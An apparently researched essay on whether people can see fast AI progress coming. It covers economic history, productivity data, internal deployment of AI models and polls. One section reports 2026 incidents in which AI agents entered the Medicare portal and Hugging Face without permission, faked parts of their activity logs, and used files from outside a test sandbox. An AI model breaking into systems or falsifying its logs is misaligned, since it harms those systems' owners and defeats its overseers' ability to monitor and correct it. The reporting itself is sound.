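Workers noticed much sooner. In about 1768 a crowd in Lancashire destroyed James Hargreaves's spinning jennies, machines that let one person spin many threads at once. Crowds attacked cotton mills in 1779, and between 1811 and 1816 the Luddites smashed textile machinery across the Midlands and the north. Ricardo had believed that machines benefited everyone, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his book conceding that the workers' fear of them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

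Handloom weavers' pay was a poor guide to what was coming. They prospered at first because spinning machines gave them plenty of cheap yarn, and some earned more than 20 shillings a week around 1800. By 1830, competition from power looms and from the many people who had taken up weaving had cut this to about 6 shillings. This fits well with Hanson's warning that wages can rise until shortly before machines take over the work.

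Historians still disagree about how visible the Industrial Revolution was. Rondo Cameron called the term a misnomer because he thought the change was so gradual. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson replied in 1992 that national averages hide what happened in particular regions and trades. Manchester's population grew about sixfold between the early 1770s and 1831, and in 1814 the magistrate Patrick Colquhoun wrote that nobody could consider the previous thirty years of British manufacturing without astonishment. The two sides are partly describing different places, since a weaver in Bolton could see the change around him, while a farm labourer in Dorset might have noticed only that cloth had become cheaper.

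Noticing early did the weavers little good. Most of them could not vote, and in 1812 Parliament responded to the Luddites by making machine-breaking a capital crime. Parliament did not pass a factory law with paid inspectors until 1833.

### Computers and the missing productivity

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity, or output per hour of work, had grown by nearly 3 percent a year in the United States between the late 1940s and 1973, then grew at about half that rate while companies bought computers in huge numbers. Growth recovered to nearly 3 percent around 1995 but slowed again ten years later.

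The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation in 1990 by comparing computers with electric motors, an example that Narayanan later applied to AI. Many factory owners first replaced one large steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The largest gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged their buildings.

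Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later pointed out that this reorganisation can make productivity look worse before it looks better. Suppose a company has 100 workers who each make 10 units a week, and it takes 10 of them off production for a year to redesign the work around a new technology. Statisticians count everyone's hours but not the value of the redesign, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. If all 100 workers then make 12 units each a week, measured productivity rises by 33 percent in the second year, although the real improvement since before the redesign is only 20 percent.

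Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, applies a similar argument to AI. GDP, or gross domestic product, is a country's total output. Messer thinks the productivity figures won't show the AI boom until companies stop using AI mainly to cut costs and start building new things with it. He may be right, but productivity growth would also be weak if AI turned out not to be very useful, and for some years nobody could tell from the totals which explanation was correct.

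### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at Yale, looked for signs that should appear before economic growth explodes. He put the singularity at the point where growth passes 20 percent a year, close to the 19 percent implied by Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

The cost of computing fell by about 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014 without making the whole economy grow faster. Nordhaus argued that this was because production also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect of cheaper computing depends on how easily it can replace these other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, companies buy so much more computing as it gets cheaper that it takes up a growing share of their costs. If it is below 1, that share shrinks, and better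 computers eventually make almost no difference to growth.

When the elasticity stays above 1, growth accelerates. Nordhaus uses the term information capital for things such as computers and software. Once it does nearly all the work, output grows at a rate of

$$g = h + s\,\frac{Y}{K}.$$

Here $h$ is the rate at which information capital improves, $s$ is the share of output that people invest, and $Y/K$ is the output from each unit of capital. Better capital produces more, so $Y/K$ also grows at the rate $h$, and the growth rate keeps rising. If $h$ is 10 percent a year, the second term doubles about every seven years. The growth rate has no upper limit in this model, but it is finite on every date.

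Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, an $h$ of 10 percent and an elasticity of 1.25. After about 70 years, growth exceeded the range of his chart. The owners of capital eventually received almost all the income, but wage growth also accelerated, reaching 200 percent a year in year 80. Ordinary people in that economy would experience the singularity as a series of enormous pay rises. But this assumes that human work always keeps some value.

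Nordhaus then checked six variables, mostly using American data up to about 2015.

| Variable | Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Highest in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of national income | Rising | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
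| Amount of capital compared with output | Rising faster and faster | Falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising, although the share of computer equipment had recently fallen | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| Productivity outside information technology | Rising, if official figures miss improvements in computers | No broad acceleration | Negative |

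Nordhaus's last test addresses the view of Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, that productivity was already exploding and statisticians had no good way to measure it. Nordhaus reasoned that if other industries were using much better computers than the statistics recorded, their productivity would appear to surge without explanation, but he found no such surge.

He also tested whether consumers were shifting spending towards products that improved quickly. In records of 89 types of spending going back to 1929, people tended to spend a slightly smaller share of their budgets on the products whose prices fell fastest. This slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

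Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near and that the two positive tests put it at least 100 years away. In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson counted four of the six predictions as rejected by the data, though the 2017 version of Nordhaus's paper treats one of those four as ambiguous. The journal version, Nordhaus (2021), came out almost two years before ChatGPT.

The evidence from one of the positive tests has since strengthened. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), workers' share of American business output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. The other 47 percent went mainly to the owners of capital. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passed 20 percent a year when capital's share reached 80 percent. At his projected increase of 0.47 percentage points a year, capital's share would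 reach that level around 2096, only slightly earlier than his original estimate of about 2100.

The straight-line projection is the weakest part of the exercise, because Nordhaus's own model describes an accelerating process and he saw no reason for the elasticity to stay constant. If AI became able to do most human work within a few years, the elasticity could rise well above anything in the historical data. In his example, output per pilot doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, but becomes infinite when it needs none. His tests measure how far machines have already replaced people, so they could all stay negative until shortly before AI removed the need for the remaining workers in much of the economy.

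### Why total output reacts late

An activity that makes up 1 percent of output and doubles within a year adds one percentage point to growth. If it has been doubling every year, it added about half a point the year before and a quarter of a point the year before that. The table shows an activity that starts at 0.1 percent of output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent a year.

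| Year | Growth of total output | The activity's share of output at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| 6 | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| 7 | 7.3% | 10% |
| 8 | 11.8% | 18% |
| 9 | 19.6% | 30% |

For five years this economy seems to be doing well, but not unusually so. By the end of the sixth year, when growth first looks unusual, the activity is 64 times its original size. The economy reaches Nordhaus's threshold only three years later. A country that needed three years to pass and enforce a law would have to agree on the cause immediately to have the law working in time for the threshold.

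Cotton output grew by about 13 percent a year in the 1780s, but the industry was probably only 1 or 2 percent of the British economy, so it added at most about a quarter of a percentage point to annual economic growth.

The table also assumes that the new product's price stays the same. If the price halves every time the quantity doubles, people keep spending the same share of their money on it. An activity that starts at 1 percent of output then adds about one point to growth every year and never more. This could easily happen with AI, since the cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling quickly. Growth in total output could then stay fairly steady while AI improved enormously.

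Early figures are also unreliable. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis first put American growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 3.4 percent (*GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). In late November it raised this by 0.9 percentage points, to 4.3 percent (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). In the example, growth doesn't rise 0.9 points above normal until the fifth year. Annual figures are steadier but take longer to arrive.

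### What only a statistician sees in 2026

The American economy was growing at 4.3 percent, compared with 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 0.2 percent at the end of 2025. Swings this large are common, so one strong quarter is weak evidence about the trend.

AI contributed to the strong quarter. Brown reports that the upward revision came from consumer spending and from business investment, which companies increased to build AI facilities and buy software. But building a data centre adds to output whether or not its AI ever proves useful, so while the figure is good evidence that investors expect a lot from AI, it is weak evidence that AI will meet those expectations.

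Productivity is a better test of usefulness. Mutikani's *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* reports that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, before the GDP revision, and by 2.1 percent over the year. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. After seven years, that difference puts output per hour about 5 percent above the old trend, a gain few people would notice at work.

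The pickup began about three years before ChatGPT appeared. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, conclude that it probably reflects causes older than generative AI. They think AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far.

Narrower figures show stronger signs. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) found that productivity in that sector, which includes software and media companies, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the whole economy. The same bank's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors. Managers have an incentive to sound modern to investors, so the sector's output per hour is better evidence. The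 industries that use AI most are probably the best place to look for early signs, much as Berg and Hudson recommended looking at Lancashire instead of the whole of Britain.

Most US companies still don't use AI. In Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms using it rose from 18 percent in November 2025 to 22 percent in July 2026. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would be using AI in early 2031. The share doesn't show how much those firms use AI, and Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use it lightly or not at all.

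Even where people use AI heavily, much of the extra work may never reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, without a matching rise in downloads. As in AI research, writing code is only one step, and someone also has to persuade people to use the product. Customers might therefore notice no change even when programmers are writing nearly three times as much code.

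### What people feel

People notice prices and pay every week. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, so the average hour of work bought slightly less than it had a year earlier. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026), the wage rise was the smallest in almost six years, and frustration with the cost of living helped the Democrats win control of Congress on 3 November.

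Voters respond to economic conditions they can feel, but they could learn almost nothing from these conditions about how fast AI was improving. Carollo and colleagues found that demand from AI data centres had even raised the price of memory chips. Someone may therefore be paying more for a laptop because of AI, with no way of knowing it.

Unemployment, which Vinge expected to rise as machines took over better jobs, has fallen. It was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, but 178,000 people left the workforce, and the rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If AI discouraged people from looking, the rate could fall even as AI took over more jobs.

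There is little sign that this explains the fall. Economists attribute the smaller workforce mainly to retirements and the Trump administration's restrictions on immigration. New claims for unemployment benefit were at their lowest in more than 57 years, and employers had about 7.7 million vacancies. The AI investment boom was also creating some manual jobs, helping factories and construction firms hire 21,000 more people in November.

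The clearest sign of trouble is among workers at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 to compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning roughly how much of the work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the study found no widespread job losses.

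The 19 percent is a gap between two groups, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10 percent, for example, a 19 percent gap would mean a fall of about 11 percent in the exposed ones. The gap could also arise without any dismissals if companies hired fewer beginners.

Economists at Google disputed the cause when Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their first version in August 2025, blaming interest rates instead, according to Fortune (2026). The timing gives that explanation some support. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March of that year, but ChatGPT didn't come out until November 30. However, the gap has kept widening since August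 2025, and higher interest rates alone don't easily explain why experienced workers in the same occupations weren't affected. AI is probably part of the cause by now, though nobody has shown how large a part.

The Straits Times describes young Americans as virtually locked out of the labour market. They and their parents will have noticed this long before an economist measures it, but they are less likely to know why it is happening. The spinners of 1768 could see the machine that was doing their work, but a graduate whose applications go unanswered can't tell whether AI, interest rates or a cautious manager is to blame.

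## 2025 and 2026: what AI companies keep internal and when the public learns of it

Neither the graduate nor the economist can see how fast AI is improving inside the companies that build it. These companies use new models for their own research before selling them. Using an AI system inside the company that built it, without releasing it to the public, is called internal deployment. It allows AI research to speed up a great deal while the products on sale change little.

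### How research can run ahead of products

In July 2025 an employee of a leading AI company told a closed workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, that he had used internal AI tools to make about a thousand new training environments (Toner, Beers and colleagues, *When AI Builds AI*, 2026). These are simulated tasks on which later models practise, and he could have made far fewer by himself. A company can do this kind of work without having any customers. It can train a model, use it to help build a better one and repeat the process, and outsiders learn of it only if the company tells them or somebody leaks it.

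Some delay before release is normal. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI reported releasing after six months of safety work. The same delay matters more when research is faster. If AI research ran at ten times its 2026 speed, which Hinton and his 21 co-authors thought possible, six months would bring five years of progress at the 2026 rate.

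A fixed delay wouldn't hide an acceleration for long, because customers would see the same speed-up six months later. A company could hide it for longer by selling weaker models. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep their largest models internal and use them to train the cheaper ones they sell, a technique called distillation. The company would then decide how much better each new product should be. Suppose its internal models double in efficiency every month, while the models it sells double every six months. After a year, the internal models would be 4,096 times as efficient as at the start, and the products four times. Customers would see steady progress and have no reason to suspect that the internal models were improving faster.

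Participants in the CSET workshop disagreed about how likely an extreme acceleration was, but broadly agreed that it could happen and that it might stay secret until the resulting systems began to operate outside the company. Some thought there would still be a warning period, because AI that excelled at AI research might at first lack the data and experience to do much else. Governments could use that time if they knew it had started.

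### What 25 researchers expected

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked what companies would do with AI that could greatly speed up AI research. Seventeen expected companies to increasingly keep the strongest coding and research systems for internal or government use. The table shows how many interviews included each main reason on either side.

| Reason | Points towards | Interviews |
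|---|---|---|
| Releasing the model would help competitors | Internal use | 12 |
| Computing power is scarce, and research may be the best use of it | Internal use | 10 |
| Other people might copy or misuse the model | Internal use | 6 |
| Companies need revenue and have to satisfy investors | Public release | 10 |
| Governments might step in | Public release | 7 |
| Some companies' business models or culture favour openness | Public release | 6 |
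| Customers know of valuable uses that the company does not | Public release | 4 |
| Secrets get out anyway | Public release | 3 |

The most specific argument is about computing power. One former employee of a leading company suggested that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case a company would lose money by renting those chips to the public. The founder of a start-up replied, in effect, that companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and can't do so without growing sales. "Holding a model back is expensive," he said. Both can be right at different times, because a company that depends on investors has to sell its best work, but investors might be willing to wait if its AI were already doing most of its research.

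The counts don't show how much weight each researcher gave a reason, and one who mentioned revenue could still have expected secrecy. The paper also gives a lower figure than seventeen. In a chart based on the 20 people who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government. The paper doesn't explain the difference. This may be because some people expected more internal use in general but still expected most companies to release something.

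The interviews are weak evidence of what the whole field believed, but better evidence of which arguments informed people thought worth making. About six in seven of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited did not take part, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject than most. Eleven participants worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and five were PhD students. One person sorted the interviews into themes, and an AI system classified the answers for the charts.

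They also suggest why outside experts might be slow to warn the public. Researchers at the leading companies said they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work, with their managers' encouragement. Academics were more sceptical, and one PhD student said anyone who raised the subject risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". That scepticism may be justified, since AI has often fallen short of what was promised and companies have a financial reason to exaggerate. But journalists and officials usually look to universities for outside experts, and in 2025 some of those experts had hardly thought about the question.

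### What outsiders could watch

The CSET workshop tried to work out which evidence would show how far AI had taken over AI research. It proposed three kinds:

- Tests of general ability, such as METR's time horizon, performance on messy tasks with unclear goals, and the ability to learn new skills while working.
- Tests of AI research itself, arranged as a ladder. AI would first write code, then run experiments, then propose ideas, and finally direct whole research programmes.
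- Signs inside companies, including how they divide spending between staff and computing, whom they hire, how large the tasks are that staff hand over to AI, and how far the best internal model is ahead of the best public one.

Tests can give early notice, because AI must be able to do a task before a company can rely on it. But the workshop's organisers knew of no benchmarks for the two highest rungs, proposing ideas and directing research, and AI must be able to do both to take over all of AI research. Outsiders might therefore see little evidence of progress on these tasks until shortly before full automation. Information from inside companies describes real work, but it arrives later, and companies may regard it as a trade secret.

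Toner and colleagues thought the gap between internal and public models would be among the easier signs to collect. It would also be one of the easiest for ordinary people to understand, because a company would only have to say that its best model was, for example, nine months ahead of anything the public could buy.

More evidence might still not settle the argument. The workshop gave the example of 2025 models struggling to operate a mouse and keyboard. Sceptics could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict a quick improvement. The second group's prediction has since held up better. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a score of 89 percent for its newest public model on part of OSWorld, a test of computer use. But a sceptic can reasonably answer that this task was easier than it looked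 and that others will prove harder, as people did after Deep Blue.

### Restricted and unreleased models in 2026

Events the following year partly tested the interviews' main prediction. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that a consortium of technology companies received access instead. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), the aim of limiting access was to let the people who maintain important software find flaws in it first. Security had come up as a reason to hold a model back in only six of the 25 interviews, while competitors had come up in twelve.

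Anthropic restricted access to the model but published a 244-page model card, a report on its abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the company's first model card for a model it wasn't selling. Anyone could read what the model could do months before they could use a similar one.

Anthropic then made a public version called Claude Fable, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos but blocks or limits requests in risky areas. The company's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) covered both versions about two months after Mythos Preview appeared. The government also intervened, but in the opposite direction from the one the seven interviewees had in mind. Mythos 5 was unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored access for a group of US organisations only after the American government lifted export controls.

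By November the public version was close to the restricted one for most purposes. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent on a test of scientific research and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. The public version was also improving quickly. On the Remote Labor Index, a test based on paid freelance projects, Fable 5.1 scored 17.9 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent. These figures are also Anthropic's own, but customers can compare the two versions on their own work. The company also cut the price of Fable from $10 to $8 per million input tokens, the units of text it charges for, according to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*. A company moving its chips from customers to internal research would be more likely to raise prices, although cheaper computing could explain the cut even if Anthropic were doing this.

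OpenAI's mathematics results fit the interviewees' expectation better. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians could verify those results without trusting OpenAI. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs might contain errors. Outsiders could learn a lot about what the model had produced, but not how much computing it had used, how often it had failed, or what else OpenAI was using it for.

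Others may also have had access to unreleased models. Denar.mk reports that selected partners used Fable 5.2 for some time before its release. On the day it came out, the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof it had obtained with an "unreleased Anthropic model", and Anthropic would neither confirm nor deny that the model was Fable.

So far, the need to sell has been stronger than the 17 researchers expected. Companies held models back for some months or limited who could use them, and then sold something similar. But outsiders know only about the unreleased models that companies or their partners chose to mention, so they can't rule out that a company kept a much better model entirely to itself in 2026.

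### How long the 2026 incidents took to come out

Incidents are easier to date than research progress because they affect someone outside the company. In 2026 several companies admitted that their AI systems had entered other organisations' computers without permission. These cases make it possible to measure the disclosure lag, the time between an event inside an AI company and the day the public can learn of it.

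The best-documented case is Australian. On 18 June an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending gained access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and texts. In Australian time, where the date was already 19 June, the delay had three parts:

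1. For up to 54 days nobody seems to have noticed. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. The government's own systems had not detected it.
2. For another 29 days OpenAI knew and the Australian government did not. The company emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, at an address where members of the public report security problems.
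3. For the last 14 days the government knew and the public did not. Staff first saw the email a day and a half after it arrived, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia). "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all," he said, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that he dated the access to 18 June, about 12 weeks before the notification. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that patient records were involved, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the government believed the same at that stage.

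The table compares this with the year's other main cases. The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's technical report on the intrusion, and those for Anthropic come from the Anadolu Agency's report of July 2026. The source for Google is The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, which cites Reuters.

| Incident | When it happened | Who told the public, and when | Time until the public could know |
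|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | The Australian prime minister, 23 September | 97 days |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July | 3 to 5 days for the intrusion, at least a week for its source |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems during tests | From April | Anthropic, 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
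| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems during a test | May | Google, by late September | Less than 5 months |

The Insider adds that Meta had admitted a similar case, which would make Google at least the fourth large developer to do so that year.

The lag was by far the shortest when the victim, Hugging Face, noticed the attack itself. It had its own reasons to tell its users, so it didn't have to wait for OpenAI. But METR, OpenAI and others didn't publish reports explaining the scale of the attack until 26 August. About 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

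Four cases are too few to establish a typical lag, and they probably understate it because the table can't include incidents that no company has discovered yet. The Medicare case came to light only because OpenAI went back through its old records, and a company that never did so might never discover a similar incident.

A sudden gain in research speed would be even harder to discover, because there would be no victim to report it. If AI began to do a year's research in a month, there would be no intruder for a company like Hugging Face to find and no email to a prime minister. The public would depend on the company choosing to publish figures about itself, as Anthropic did when it released "previously unreported data" in *When AI builds itself*.

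### What reporting laws covered by December 2026

Some governments already require companies to report incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of the largest models. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office summaries of any catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. A company that fails to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million.

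The law therefore covers internal deployment, but its thresholds are high. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Mission Local). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, thought the governor was wrong to veto his broader bill and sign this one.

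The official's answer may not have been final. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, and 16 days after the hearing, METR published its finding that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

If SB 53 had covered the Medicare incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 27 August instead of writing on 10 September, because the 15 days start when a company discovers an incident. That would have cut two weeks from the 97-day delay, and the report would have gone to officials in California, not Australia. A reporting deadline doesn't shorten the weeks before anyone notices an incident, which were the longest part of the delay. On 22 August OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen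 its AI safety laws*. Such a rule could help companies notice incidents sooner.

Reports to the state also don't automatically reach the public. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, although officials may share them with the legislature and other parts of government. The California Legislature's text also makes the summaries about internal use confidential. The state will publish anonymised summaries of incidents from 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. So throughout 2026, a company could have reported everything on time without any ordinary Californian hearing about it.

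SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, but New York's does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Australia's government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. The European Union could already enforce its rules on general-purpose models, but Toner and colleagues warn that the AI Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally and only outside Europe. They also found that neither California's law nor Europe's code of practice did much to reveal how far AI had automated AI research. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) similarly thought that California still had to make sure it received enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for AI that improves itself.

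Stricter rules could leave officials knowing less. Workshop participants who had worked in government said that AI companies were often willing to share information informally. A legal duty might put lawyers in charge of what companies disclose. It could also lock the wrong measurements into law just as the technology changes. These are good reasons to keep informal contacts alongside the rules, but the public would still have to wait for the information officials get that way.

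### Evaluators, reporters and staff

Outside evaluators can check a company's claims about itself before events show whether they were right. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which readers of the published report could not have discovered. METR also said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in that report alone.

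Later in the year, according to Denar.mk, METR estimated that internal models were roughly doubling the speed of Anthropic's AI progress, though with many uncertainties. Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling in its pace. The two findings may differ because of their dates or methods, but outsiders now had a second estimate to compare with the company's.

Outside evaluators mostly see what companies choose to show them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. If they keep these promises, evaluators could follow internal models continuously. By contrast, testing before public release, such as METR, Frontier Design and the UK AI Security Institute did on Anthropic's November models, can come after months of internal use.

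Tests are also becoming harder to interpret. In more than 1,800 trial scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the environment in 3.1 percent of cases, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But the new models also remarked more often than other recent Claude models that they might be under evaluation, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour elsewhere harder to predict.

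So far, reporters have added details about incidents more often than they have revealed them first. A government first announced the Medicare case, a victim the Hugging Face case, and a developer the Anthropic case. But ABC News in Australia later obtained OpenAI's email, and a senator's request led the government to release its correspondence in November. Without these disclosures, the public would have known that the notification was late, but not that the prime minister's office didn't hear of it for another nine days. The correspondence also shows that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready, so the prospect of publicity may have hurried them.

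Employees know the most about what a company keeps internal, and they risk the most by revealing it. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain staff who report catastrophic risks, and lets those staff sue if they are punished. Toner and colleagues point out that most older protections cover only people who report illegal conduct, which is little help to someone who sees something alarming but lawful. A company that doubled the speed of its research and told nobody would not obviously be breaking any law. An employee who warned the public would have to argue that the speed itself was a catastrophic risk, and a court might not agree.

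## 2022 to 2026: what ordinary people have noticed

Ordinary people can't see the models that companies keep internal, but they have seen plenty of AI products and news since ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. By 2026 about 1.2 billion people, roughly one in seven, used ChatGPT every week. Opinion surveys give some idea of how many people have heard of the change in AI, how many recognise its scale, and what they want done about it.

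### Nearly everyone has heard of AI

In February 2026, 96 percent of American adults said they knew at least a little about AI, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). About half had heard a lot about it, up from 26 percent in 2022. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them every day.

Awareness of AI may have stopped growing. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed about 1,300 Americans in February and March, then mostly the same people again in June and July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI went from 78 to 76 percent, and the share who used it almost every day fell from 22 to 16 percent. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found little change over a longer period. In April 2025, 47 percent of Americans felt they knew a great deal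 or a good amount about AI, and 45 percent did in March 2026.

People who have heard of AI may not have heard of the Singularity. When Gottfried and colleagues asked which technology first came to mind, about three in ten people named chatbots, and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. But the basic idea is no longer obscure. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that most Americans expected someone to develop superhuman AI. Vinge's forecast that the idea would become commonplace before the Singularity arrived has held up so far.

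### Worry grew for years, then barely moved in 2026

In June 2026, 52 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Most of the rise among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years, while concern among younger adults kept climbing and reached 55 percent.

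The share of people who think AI does more harm than good depends on which answers a pollster offers. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) puts it at 39 percent, but another 52 percent chose "equal amounts" of harm and good. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and 53 percent said harm. Comparing one pollster's results over time is therefore safer than comparing results from different pollsters.

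| Pollster | Answer | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI | 37% (2021) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Pew Research Center | AI will lead to fewer American jobs over 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
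| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's effect on the country will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |

Gallup's increase is less dramatic than it looks, because the figure had already been 40 percent in 2023.

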